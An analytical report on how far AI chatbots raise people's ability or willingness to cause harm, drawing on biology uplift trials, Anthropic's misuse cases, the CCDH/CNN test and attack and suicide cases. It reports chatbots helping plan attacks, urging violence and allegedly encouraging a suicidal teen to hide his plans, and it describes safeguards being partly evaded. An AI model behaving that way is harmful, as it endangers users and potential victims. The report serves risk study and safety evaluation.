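In February 2026, researchers published two much larger studies of novices. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested people on eight sets of problems relevant to biological security. ("LLM" stands for large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, and "in silico" means on a computer.) Over two months, ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills mostly did one longer task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks.

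AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but these figures appear to be ratios of odds rather than of accuracy. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4, which is still a large effect.

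Novices scored 5 percent on a virology troubleshooting test without AI and 28 percent with it. Expert virologists using the internet scored 22 percent. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison does not show that AI turned novices into experts.

AI did not help on only one set, a long virology problem on which novices scored 53 percent with AI and 58 percent without it. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper that explained the central technique, so the control group did not have to find it. This result fits the idea that AI helps largely by finding the right information, although the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions for this problem.

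Participants did not always recognize which help mattered most. Only 12 percent rated error detection as AI's most useful contribution, compared with 35 percent for explanations of concepts. But when the researchers had an AI model classify the written answers, the results showed that access to AI raised by 37 percentage points the share in which someone had corrected a major error. There was no significant change in how often people explained things independently. The estimate for error correction is rough, with a confidence interval from 6 to 67 points, but it suggests that troubleshooting is an important part of uplift.

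AI models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 percent alone, while novices with AI scored 25 percent. People who deferred more to the AI tended to do better. Many of the novices therefore got less help than the models could have given, and someone more skilled at using AI might gain more.

Most of the models had safeguards, but about 90 percent of participants with AI gave no indication that these made the work difficult. Zhang and colleagues describe their finding as a potential attention hazard, since people could learn from it that AI can lower the barrier to dangerous biology. They published it because they thought concealing it would make it harder to prepare defences.

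### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a real laboratory. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and paid them to attend 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

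The participants attempted five tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that is not known to cause disease. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing the virus. The participants had to work out their own methods and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The judges did not know which participants had used AI.

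Researchers blocked AI tools for the control group, including AI summaries in search results. Four of the group's 76 members admitted occasionally using AI, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. The control group could read online forums but not post questions, so it had less help than a real internet user could get. The AI group used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers, so the trial measured what the models could contribute if safeguards did not interfere.

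| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Estimate for the core tasks, from data on all five tasks | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| Estimate for a typical task of this kind, from the same data | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

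The main result shows no benefit from AI, with 5.2 percent succeeding with it and 6.6 percent without it, but the groups differed by only one successful participant. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without it. Because far fewer people succeeded, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

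Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. According to the model, there is a 95 percent probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62, and about an 86 percent probability that AI helped at all. A figure of 0.74 would mean AI reduced success by about a quarter. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than one planned in advance.

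Other results also suggest a modest benefit. The AI group successfully grew cells about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of its members reached the step. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that AI probably had no large effect, which seems a fair reading of the combined estimate. The main result alone would not justify saying that AI gave no help.

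Small gains on separate tasks could compound. If AI made a person 1.42 times as likely to succeed at each of three independent tasks, that person would be about 2.9 times as likely to complete all three. The trial showed no sign of such an effect, but only nine people completed the core tasks, so it was very unlikely to detect one.

### How both results can be true

Both studies used models from about the same period, so the models do not explain the difference in results. Chance probably does not explain all of it either. Converted from odds to accuracy, the lower end of the computer study's interval is an uplift of about 2.4. The laboratory estimate for a typical task goes up to 2.62, so the two ranges barely overlap.

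One reason is that the control groups started at very different levels. Novices without AI got only about 5 percent of the computer problems right, which left a lot of room for improvement. In the laboratory, 55 percent of the control group learned to grow cells. Even if everyone in the AI group had succeeded, the uplift on that task would have been only 1.8.

The control group in the laboratory could also learn by trying. Participants had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, and they could watch videos of people doing similar work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. On a written test, people usually don't find out that their first answer was wrong, so those without AI have less chance to catch up.

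Laboratory work requires the skill to carry out a plan as well as a correct plan on paper. Suppose AI raises the share of people with a correct plan from 5 to 17 percent, and one in ten people with a correct plan has the manual skill to carry it out. Success then rises from 0.5 to 1.7 percent. The uplift is still a factor of 3.4, but with 77 people in each group, the expected number of successes is about 0.4 without AI and 1.3 with it, and a trial of that size could not detect the difference.

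Difficult manual work can make an uplift hard to detect without removing it. If thousands of people attempted the task, the same uplift would produce many more successes.

### Why AI did not help more in the laboratory

The laboratory result started a dispute about what had held the novices back. One explanation is that they lacked tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn some skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, better from a demonstration than from text. The popularity of YouTube supports this, and so does the finding that people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

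But the tasks people failed do not fit this explanation well. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor, yet most participants managed it. Assembling DNA, which requires a lot of computer analysis before the manual work, proved much harder. Hong and colleagues found that the models often recommended the wrong materials for this task.

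In November 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, and RAND published a closer look at that task. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way of joining them, then do the work by hand. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reread participants' conversations with the models and checked them against laboratory notebooks.

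The notebooks showed that only 29 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials could have succeeded in their last attempt, however good their manual work was. Of the others, 27 used the wrong pieces of DNA and four used the right pieces with the wrong method. The original analysis had made it seem that most of the failures came from the manual work, because 56 of the 60 had asked for the right materials and only 12 completed the task. But many people had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

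The success rate at the manual stage was therefore 12 out of 29 (41 percent) instead of 12 out of 56 (21 percent). Of the 48 people who requested materials but failed, 31 had made a choice that could not work and 17 failed despite workable choices. Poor choices accounted for more of the failures on this task than manual work did, but manual work was still a serious obstacle.

The 41 percent figure may be too high for novices in general. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, and some who chose badly might have failed anyway. A wrong choice in a notebook doesn't prove that a model recommended it, although Rodriguez and colleagues found frequent wrong advice in the conversations. Their analysis covers one task, so it doesn't show that bad advice was the main obstacle in the whole trial.

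Lack of skill in using AI may have contributed to both problems. A novice may not know what to ask or how to recognize a wrong answer. An image could help a model diagnose a failed experiment, but 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded one. In the Los Alamos study, an early version of the AI assistant kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. An experienced scientist would have ignored that advice, but it confused the novices.

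The dispute matters because better models can fix bad advice more easily than they can make up for a lack of manual skill. A trial from 2025 is a poor guide to what novices could do with later models if wrong choices caused most of the failures, but its result should hold for longer if lack of manual skill was the main barrier.

### What newer models change

The trial tested models from mid-2025, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice, no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and answer badly written questions better.

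If all 60 people who requested materials had made workable choices, and 41 percent of them had then succeeded, a rough estimate is that about 25 people would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. The true number could be lower, since people might ignore good advice or struggle more with the manual work. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with newer models to find out. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described larger uplift as something future studies could find.

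Developers also have newer results, mostly for written plans. Anthropic's 2026 system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model, a published account of the model's safety testing, describes a trial with biologists who had doctorates. Their plans for a catastrophic biological scenario scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, but none was fully viable. This suggests that uplift is not limited to novices. Like the computer study, however, the trial measured what people could write down rather than what they could do in a laboratory.

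Anthropic has also become less sure that its models cannot give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), the company wrote that its 2025 models clearly could not, but that for its current models "the evidence is no longer certain". It therefore added stronger safeguards as a precaution, which does not show how much uplift the models provide.

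Laboratory trials are slow compared with the pace of new models. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI, helped run the Active Site trial and reports that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR proposes running such trials about every six months and using them to check quicker tests, such as sets of exam questions. Companies would then know whether a high score on a quick test means people can do more in practice.

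A trial can also underestimate or overestimate the help that a real attacker would get. METR emphasizes that a trial measures a model's ability combined with the participants' skill in using it, so people who learned to use AI better could gain more. Participants also worked only four hours a day and could not study the tasks at home. But they had a fully equipped laboratory, whereas an attacker would have to find one, obtain the materials and avoid being caught.

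Even a much larger uplift in the laboratory would not raise the risk of an attack by the same factor. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters how a finding of fivefold uplift in a future trial would change the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, and they associated it with a doubling. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but it makes sense if laboratory skill is only one of several things an attacker needs.

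### What people have tried to do with Claude

Trials measure how much AI helps volunteers with harmless tasks, but AI companies can see some of what people actually try to do with it. Anthropic describes cases in which it disrupted misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. They include six cases involving conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four, people used Claude to develop weapons software or design weapons systems. In the other two, they used it for procurement or intelligence gathering.

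Help with troubleshooting deserves separate attention because a printed manual cannot provide an analysis of a user's particular failure. In the Yemeni case, a group was using Claude in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, and within hours of the test's apparent failure, its members asked Claude to help work out what had gone wrong.

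Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. Claude may still have added to the group's ability, since the group might have taken much longer to reach a test without it. But the test doesn't prove that the group got that far because of Claude. The people in the weapons development cases already had relevant expertise and access to hardware, and nobody can observe how far they would have got with human engineers or another company's model.

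Anthropic uses "uplift" more broadly here than the trials do, to include gains in speed and scale. By that definition, a team that finishes the same software in half the time has received uplift even if it would have succeeded anyway. Such gains are reasonable to measure, but a reader can't compare them directly with a ratio such as 1.42.

Anthropic also describes five cases in biology. The users were working scientists, and some were doing research that could make pathogens more dangerous but could also help develop vaccines or treatments. The company does not claim that they intended harm. In one case, the user had only older, weaker models, and the company judged that these provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. In another, a more capable model drafted a complete grant application in about an hour.

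Anthropic takes these cases as evidence that scientists linked to states of concern want to use its models and will evade its controls to do so, but not as evidence that Claude is about to enable a biological attack. None of the weapons or biology cases involved the company's most capable model classes, so the cases provide little evidence of how much those models could help.

Unlike the novices in the trials, most people in these cases already had professional skills, so they could probably recognize bad advice and carry out good advice. They may therefore gain more from AI than novices do, even though they need it less. METR argues that researchers should start testing how much AI helps experts with laboratory work, although such trials would be harder to design and staff.

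The cases can't show how common such attempts are. Anthropic chose them because they were notable or new, and it could report only what it had detected. A novice who openly asks for help with a weapon may get a refusal at once and never appear in such a report.

Some attacks require much less skill. Authorities say gunmen have used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada, according to ABC News. In such cases, whether the chatbot encouraged the attacker may matter more than whether it taught him anything.

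## How to check whether a chatbot also strengthens the wish to act

A chatbot could make someone more willing to do harm by giving them a person to imitate or by encouraging them directly. Contagion studies are relevant to the first only if the conversation resembles the publicity those studies examined. They do not measure direct encouragement, and neither do uplift trials, whose volunteers have already agreed to attempt the task.

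### What a private answer lacks

A plain how-to answer differs from news of a famous death in four ways, and a chatbot can remove some of these differences by adding to the answer.

| Condition | After a publicized act | In a private how-to answer | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real person to identify with | A named celebrity or attacker | Usually nobody | Praise of a past attacker, or role-play as one |
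| Mass publicity | Millions of people see the story | One user sees the answer | Nothing the chatbot writes, unless someone publishes it |
| A shared moment | People react in the same few weeks | Users ask at different times | A news event that sends many users to the chatbot at once |
| Social reward | Sympathy, fame or admiration | None in a bare list of steps | Flattery, or a promise that others will admire the act |

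Probably the most important difference from a publicized act is that a user who gets only a list of steps has nobody to praise or emulate. Baumgartner (2025), in *AI at the Centre*, describes how a man who killed six people in California in 2014 became a model for later attackers. One praised him by name on Facebook before killing 11 people in Toronto in 2018. Another mentioned him in a video before a fatal shooting in Florida the same year.

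A chatbot can supply that person, for instance by writing admiringly about a past attacker or playing him in a role-play. Unlike a news story, this exemplar replies to the user personally, which could make the influence stronger. It could also be weaker, because the user knows that the conversation is artificial. Contagion studies cannot settle this because they did not examine anything similar. A factual answer about a past attack also mentions a real attacker, but it does not express approval.

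Publicity also lets people see how others respond to an act. Someone who reads about a celebrity's suicide can see the public grief and attention that follow. A chatbot may give similar answers to thousands of people, but none of them sees how the others react.

People talk to chatbots at different times, which makes any effect on their willingness to act harder to detect. Researchers found the effect of celebrity suicides because the extra deaths fell within a few weeks of the news. If chatbots led 100 more people a year to act, at random times, that would add about two people a week, with no spike for researchers to find. The absence of a visible rise is therefore weak evidence that chatbots do not make people more willing to act.

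### Encouragement without an example

Encouragement is output that approves of a harmful wish or urges the user to act on it. A chatbot can encourage a user by agreeing with a grievance, praising their resolve, or telling them to go ahead. Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to agree with users and flatter them "sycophancy". If a user writes that a politician deserves to be hurt and the chatbot agrees, the user may become more willing to attack, even though they have not learned about any attacker or technique.

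Much of this falls outside Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, because urging someone to attack is close to a command and confirming a delusion spreads a falsehood. Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* describes a suit the law firm filed for the estate of a Connecticut woman. The firm alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her son's paranoid delusions for months before he killed her and took his own life. If so, the danger came from false reassurance, which an evaluator looking only for instructions or famous attackers would have missed.

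A reader can check a transcript for encouragement by extending the deletion test for examples and instructions. The reader deletes the steps and every mention of other people who acted, then looks at what the chatbot still says about the user's wish. If it calls the wish reasonable, brave or overdue, the conversation contains encouragement.

The next check is whether and when the user's statements changed. The evidence of influence is stronger if the user was undecided before the chatbot approved of the plan and set a date afterwards than if the user arrived with a date. It also matters whether the user or the chatbot first raised the idea. Even a clear change proves little by itself, because something that happened offline between the two messages may have caused it.

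An experiment could deal with that problem. Researchers could randomly assign people to a chatbot that agrees with them or to a neutral one, and then offer everyone the chance to do something mildly hostile but harmless, such as sending an angry complaint. If *w*<sub>agreeing</sub> and *w*<sub>neutral</sub> are the shares of each group that do it, the effect of encouragement is

*w*<sub>agreeing</sub> / *w*<sub>neutral</sub>

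If 30 of 200 people send the complaint after talking to the agreeable chatbot and 20 of 200 do so after talking to the neutral one, the ratio is 1.5. This resembles the uplift ratio, but it measures willingness instead of success. The ratio might not carry over to violent attacks, because people who are easily talked into a complaint may be impossible to talk into violence.

### The test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN

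One large test scored chatbots separately on helping users plan violent attacks and on discouraging them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit, worked with CNN to test ten popular chatbots in 18 scenarios in November and December 2025. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys. The scenarios included school shootings, assassinations and bombings, and the prompts hinted at the user's intentions, for example through racist remarks.

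Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that, on average, the chatbots assisted the user about three quarters of the time and discouraged the user in 12 percent of cases. To count as discouraging the user, a chatbot had to recognize violent intent and warn about safety, moral or legal consequences, according to Briefly's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes*. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* has results for several individual chatbots.

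| Chatbot | Assisted | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% | Not consistently |
| Meta AI | 97% | Not consistently |
| ChatGPT | 61% | Not consistently |
| Snapchat's My AI | Less than half | Not consistently |
| Anthropic's Claude | Less than half | 76% |
| Average of all ten | About 75% | 12% |

The 12 percent average for discouragement depends heavily on one chatbot, Claude. If each chatbot gave the same number of replies, Claude contributed more than 7 of the 12 percentage points, and the other nine discouraged users only about 5 percent of the time.

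My AI shows why the two scores need to be separate. It usually refused to help, which limits what a user can do, but it did not consistently challenge the user's wish to act. A chatbot could also do the opposite, warning the user and then helping anyway. If that help made an attacker 1.5 times as likely to succeed, the warning would have to prevent a third of attempts to keep the number of successful attacks the same, because 1.5 × 2/3 = 1.

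A chatbot that fails to discourage violence is not necessarily encouraging it. The clearest encouragement came from Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, which urged violence in seven cases, including against a politician and the head of a health insurance company. After a user had talked about punishing a politician, DeepSeek ended its advice with "Happy (and safe) shooting!" A hesitant user could easily read that as approval, though it is not an instruction to attack.

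In another test, the supposed user expressed interest in the California attacker of 2014, and Meta's chatbot answered his practical questions in promotional language. The user had mentioned the attacker first, so the chatbot did not supply someone to imitate, but it did nothing to make the attacker less attractive as a role model.

Google replied that the researchers had tested an older model that no longer powered its Gemini chatbot. According to AFP's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks*, the company added that its current model had responded appropriately to the vast majority of the prompts and had given no "actionable" information beyond what is available in a library or on the open web. The claim about actionable information concerns uplift, so even if it is correct, it doesn't show whether the chatbot discouraged anyone. OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" and said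 it had since strengthened its safeguards, while Meta said it had fixed the problem.

Gizmodo also found the results limited in scope and statistical rigour. A larger problem here is that the researchers never intended to attack anyone, so they had no wish to act that a chatbot could strengthen or weaken. The test measured what chatbots wrote, not how it affected people. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, said that within minutes a user could move from "a vague violent impulse to a more detailed, actionable plan". The results support his claim about the plan but don't show whether the impulse grew stronger. Short tests may also miss encouragement that builds over months of conversation.

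### What the record shows about three attacks

Reports about the test often mention three real attackers who had used chatbots. In each case, the evidence about what the attacker wanted beforehand is separate from the evidence about what the chatbot supplied, and one is stronger than the other.

On January 1, 2025, a US Army Green Beret blew up a truck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas and died by suicide. Seven other people had minor injuries. In notes quoted in The Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025), he called the explosion a "wake up call" and referred to comrades he had lost and lives he had taken. ABC News' *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack* (2025) adds that he had received mental health care over the previous year and wanted to make the act as public as possible.

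These grievances came largely from his experience of war and his view of the country. According to police, he asked ChatGPT practical questions, including some about explosives and where to buy materials. OpenAI said the chatbot gave him publicly available information and warned him against harmful or illegal activities. The police account contains no sign that it encouraged him. The case therefore looks like one of instruction, although it is hard to say how much the answers added to what a trained soldier already knew.

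His motive is still not fully clear. Fox News reported that the final police report, released in November 2025, gave few new details, and that the Department of War had classified the manifesto he left on his phone. The manifesto could change our understanding of what he wanted, but it might not show what ChatGPT contributed.

In the Finnish town of Pirkkala, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school on May 20, 2025. All three survived. In *Prompted to Harm*, Solea (2025) analysed a one-page manifesto the boy had sent to a newspaper. He wrote that he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting", had spent six months preparing, partly with ChatGPT, and had planned an attack before. MTV Uutiset reported that the court found he had sought to kill the girls and to become famous for it. The court convicted him of attempted murder but did not punish him, because a psychiatric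 evaluation had found him not criminally responsible.

Police found that the attacker in a school stabbing had made hundreds of searches with AI beforehand. Some were about how to carry out a stabbing and what the police would do, and others were about mass killings and school shootings, according to MCAC's *School stabber convicted of three counts of attempted murder*, which summarizes a report by the Finnish broadcaster Yle. The searches about earlier killings could have given him people to imitate as well as information to use. But the list of topics does not show whether the answers praised anyone, discouraged him or only gave facts.

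The manifesto is also less reliable evidence of his motive because he did not write it alone. Solea considers it plausible but unconfirmed that ChatGPT structured the plan or rephrased other parts, and notes that some of the philosophical language may have come from the chatbot. The earlier plan suggests that he had wanted to act for some time, but without its date nobody can tell whether it came before he started using ChatGPT. He also admitted that he had doubts, which he overcame because he feared he would regret not acting. Encouragement or discouragement could have mattered most then, so his conversations from that period would be more informative than the total number of searches.

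The most serious of the three attacks was in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. An 18-year-old killed eight people at her home and a school, then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 over use linked to violence. According to Fortune (2026), the company has acknowledged that it considered alerting the police but did not, and that she kept using ChatGPT despite the ban. An OpenAI executive said the account had not shown "credible and imminent planning".

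Most of what is known about the conversations comes from allegations in lawsuits. In a suit filed in March 2026, a victim's family alleged that ChatGPT had given the attacker guidance for a mass attack and described earlier attacks, meadowlakeNOW reported. The family also alleged that ChatGPT had acted as a "pseudo-therapist". Further suits in April focused on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One alleged that OpenAI's safety team had urged managers to notify the authorities, according to Michigan Public (2026).

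The Canadian Press' *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge, B.C., shooter* (2026) reports a newer allegation from the husband of an educational assistant who died in the attack. He alleges that the attacker repeatedly asked ChatGPT for stories about her committing gun violence, including a mass shooting, and that it wrote them. If so, the stories restored one of the conditions in the contagion studies, someone to identify with, although here that person was a fictional version of herself. The stories could have served as rehearsal and made a real attack easier to imagine. But she asked for them, so they could also have been a symptom of a wish she already had.

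Of the three cases, this one has the weakest public evidence about what the attacker wanted before she used a chatbot. The flagged conversations show that she was describing gun violence at least eight months before the attack, but they cannot show what she wanted before they began. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that Mother Jones published an account of the chats in September 2026 without describing its sources. OpenAI has since lost an attempt to keep the logs secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. The full logs could show whether she or the chatbot first raised the idea of an attack, and how the chatbot responded as the conversations went on.

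### What the suicide lawsuits allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The Los Angeles Times (2025) quoted their claim that ChatGPT "wasn't just providing information" but was "cultivating a relationship" with their son and drawing him away from people who could support him.

In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, Adam's parents allege both routes to harm, as well as encouragement. They say ChatGPT gave him detailed information about methods, discussed why an earlier attempt had failed, which is troubleshooting, and answered a question about how a celebrity had died, which combines a publicized act with information about a method. They also allege that ChatGPT treated his plans as understandable, offered to help him write a note, and advised him against opening up to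 his mother. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find out and stop him, it allegedly urged him to keep the evidence hidden.

That last exchange, if accurate, is stronger evidence of harm than general sympathy would be, because Adam was describing a way he might be saved and the reply made it less likely. Other replies in the complaint discouraged him from acting. In one from March 2025, ChatGPT told him that the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to. Because the chatbot both encouraged and discouraged him, a reader who saw only one of these messages would misjudge the conversation.

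OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its court filing, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about having recurring suicidal thoughts several years before he first used it. The complaint supports the second point, quoting Adam as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11.

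A chatbot could influence whether and when people attempt suicide even if they had suicidal thoughts before using it. Many people have such thoughts for years without making an attempt. In March, Adam wrote that fear and a little hope were holding him back. He was ambivalent, so his willingness to act could have risen or fallen.

Counts are not much help either. Adam's parents say ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did, but some of those mentions must have been in messages that urged him to get help. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals does not show what the chatbot wrote in the rest of the conversation. Both sides are also selecting from thousands of messages to support a legal argument.

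In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that is roughly 1.2 million people a week. The estimate doesn't show how the conversations affect them, since many were probably suicidal before they opened ChatGPT.

To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who got different replies. A company could provide the data when it gives a new version of a chatbot to some users before others. If the share of users who later showed signs of planning fell faster in the group with the new version, the new replies probably helped. This comparison could still mislead, because users who feel judged by the new version might stop mentioning suicide without feeling any better.

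### Why cases cannot give a rate

To calculate the rate of harm, researchers need to know how many people were harmed and how many used a chatbot in a similar state of mind. Lawsuits and news reports cover only some of the people harmed. The rate also means little unless researchers can estimate what would have happened without the chatbot.

Chatbots have so many users that a few dozen lawsuits over suicides could appear whether a chatbot raised or lowered the suicide rate. At a rate of 10 per 100,000 people a year, about 80,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. Many of them would have discussed their feelings with it, and some of those conversations would look damning afterwards. If the chatbot raised or lowered the rate by 5 percent, there would be about 4,000 more or fewer deaths a year.

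Cases also become public unevenly. Adam's parents learned about his conversations only because they searched his devices. Other families may never look, so the known cases could be a small fraction of the total. Benefits are also easy to miss, because when a chatbot talks someone out of suicide or an attack, nobody has a reason to sue and the news rarely reports it. Counting only known cases therefore misses both harms and benefits, and nobody knows which it misses more of.

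Cases are still useful because a single authentic transcript of a chatbot urging someone to act proves that its safeguards can fail in that way. Developers can then look for the same failure elsewhere.

### When an AI-assisted attack becomes an example

News coverage can turn an attacker who got only private instructions into a public model for others. The Pirkkala attacker filmed the stabbing, and the footage spread online. In just over a day, members of GIFCT, a group through which technology companies coordinate against terrorist content, added 53 digital fingerprints of videos to a shared database that platforms use to find copies, according to GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2025). The companies were responding to the danger of the publicity, which existed whether or not ChatGPT had helped the boy.

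Solea found that users of the main incel forum, a site for men who blame women for their lack of a partner, claimed the attack as part of their own violent "rebellion", although there was no evidence that the boy had identified with them. An audience can adopt an attacker as a model even if he never sought its approval, and later readers may imitate the forum's version of him.

Reports that an attacker used a chatbot add another risk, because they may suggest the same tool to people who had not thought of it. After the Las Vegas explosion, the sheriff called the use of ChatGPT a "game changer" at a press briefing. He was warning other police forces, but he was also, in effect, telling would-be attackers that a chatbot might be worth trying. Contagion studies are directly relevant to this kind of coverage because it shows a mass audience a real person and gives them a reason to think about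 him.

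## How to weigh the two routes and choose a safeguard

The expected number of successes is the number of attempts, *A*, times the share that succeed, *s*. An exemplar mainly raises *A*, and instructions mainly raise *s*. Multiplying by *h*, the average harm from each success, gives the expected harm:

*A* × *s* × *h*

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to compare the harm people could do with and without AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits *A* into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. It calls an increase in total attempts "volume uplift" and an increase in the success rate "efficacy uplift".

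### The ceiling on what instructions can add

Because a success rate cannot exceed 100 percent, instructions can multiply the number of successes by at most 1/*s*, where *s* is the current success rate. If 60 percent of attempts already succeed, instructions can multiply successes by at most 1.67. If only 5 percent succeed, instructions could in principle multiply successes by 20. The number of attempts is limited only by the number of people who might try.

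The actual effect may be far below the ceiling. Even a perfect manual may leave a success rate of 5 percent unchanged if people fail because they lack skill or can't get past a locked door.

### A worked example

Suppose 200 people attempt an act, and a publicized example inspires another 20 to try it. These numbers and the success rates below are invented, but the increase for the hard act uses the 1.42-fold uplift that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task.

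| | Hard act | Easy act |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate without instructions | 5% | 60% |
| Success rate with instructions | 7.1% | 66% |
| Successes with neither | 10 | 120 |
| Successes with the exemplar only | 11 (+1) | 132 (+12) |
| Successes with instructions only | 14.2 (+4.2) | 132 (+12) |
| Successes with both | 15.62 (+5.62) | 145.2 (+25.2) |

The route with the larger percentage increase adds more. The exemplar raises attempts by 10 percent in both columns. Instructions raise the success rate by 42 percent for the hard act, so they add about four times as much as the exemplar. For the easy act, instructions raise the success rate by 10 percent, so the two routes add the same amount.

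The smaller increase for the easy act is a reasonable assumption, though the ceiling would allow a 1.42-fold uplift there too. If instructions multiplied the odds of success instead of the success rate, an improvement that raises a 5 percent success rate to 7.1 percent would raise a 60 percent rate to about 68.5 percent.

Instructions still add more successes to the easy act (12) than to the hard one (4.2). They matter more for the hard act only in comparison with the exemplar, or if each hard success does far more harm. If a successful hard act did ten times the damage of a successful easy one, the 4.2 extra successes would do as much damage as 42 easy ones.

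Together, the exemplar and the instructions add 5.62 successes for the hard act, which is 0.42 more than the sum of their separate effects, 1 and 4.2. The extra 0.42 comes from the 20 people the exemplar inspired, because the instructions raise their success rate by 2.1 percentage points. For the easy act, the same interaction adds 1.2 successes.

Because the two influences interact, adding the benefits of separate safeguards can count some of the benefit twice. When both influences are present, removing the exemplar prevents 1.42 successes of the hard act and removing the instructions prevents 4.62. The sum is 6.04, but removing both prevents only 5.62. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the logarithms of the increases, which add up exactly. By that method, the exemplar accounts for 21 percent of the combined effect on the hard act and the instructions for 79 percent.

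### Why a laboratory figure does not carry over to attacks

The example uses 1.42 to make the arithmetic concrete, not as an estimate of how much AI would help an attacker. Across the trial's 95 percent interval, 0.74 to 2.62, instructions would lead to anywhere from 2.6 fewer successful hard acts to 16.2 more. Instructions add more than the exemplar does only if the true uplift is above 1.10.

An attacker would also face work that the trial left out. Participants did simplified versions of some tasks, particularly the DNA assembly, and did not combine the tasks into one project. But Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, partly because people may soon use AI with better tools.

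An attacker usually has to complete several steps to succeed. Suppose a plan has three steps with a 50, 20 and 50 percent chance of success, so the whole plan works 5 percent of the time. If AI makes the first step certain but doesn't help with the others, the plan works 10 percent of the time. Making all three steps certain would multiply the success rate by 20, but help with the first step alone can at most double it.

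Anterola and colleagues apply this reasoning to biological attacks, which they divide into six stages. AI has helped most with the stages that depend on information, while those that depend on materials or practical skill still hold attackers back. They consider this protection temporary, because automated laboratories and design tools are starting to do work that used to require skilled people.

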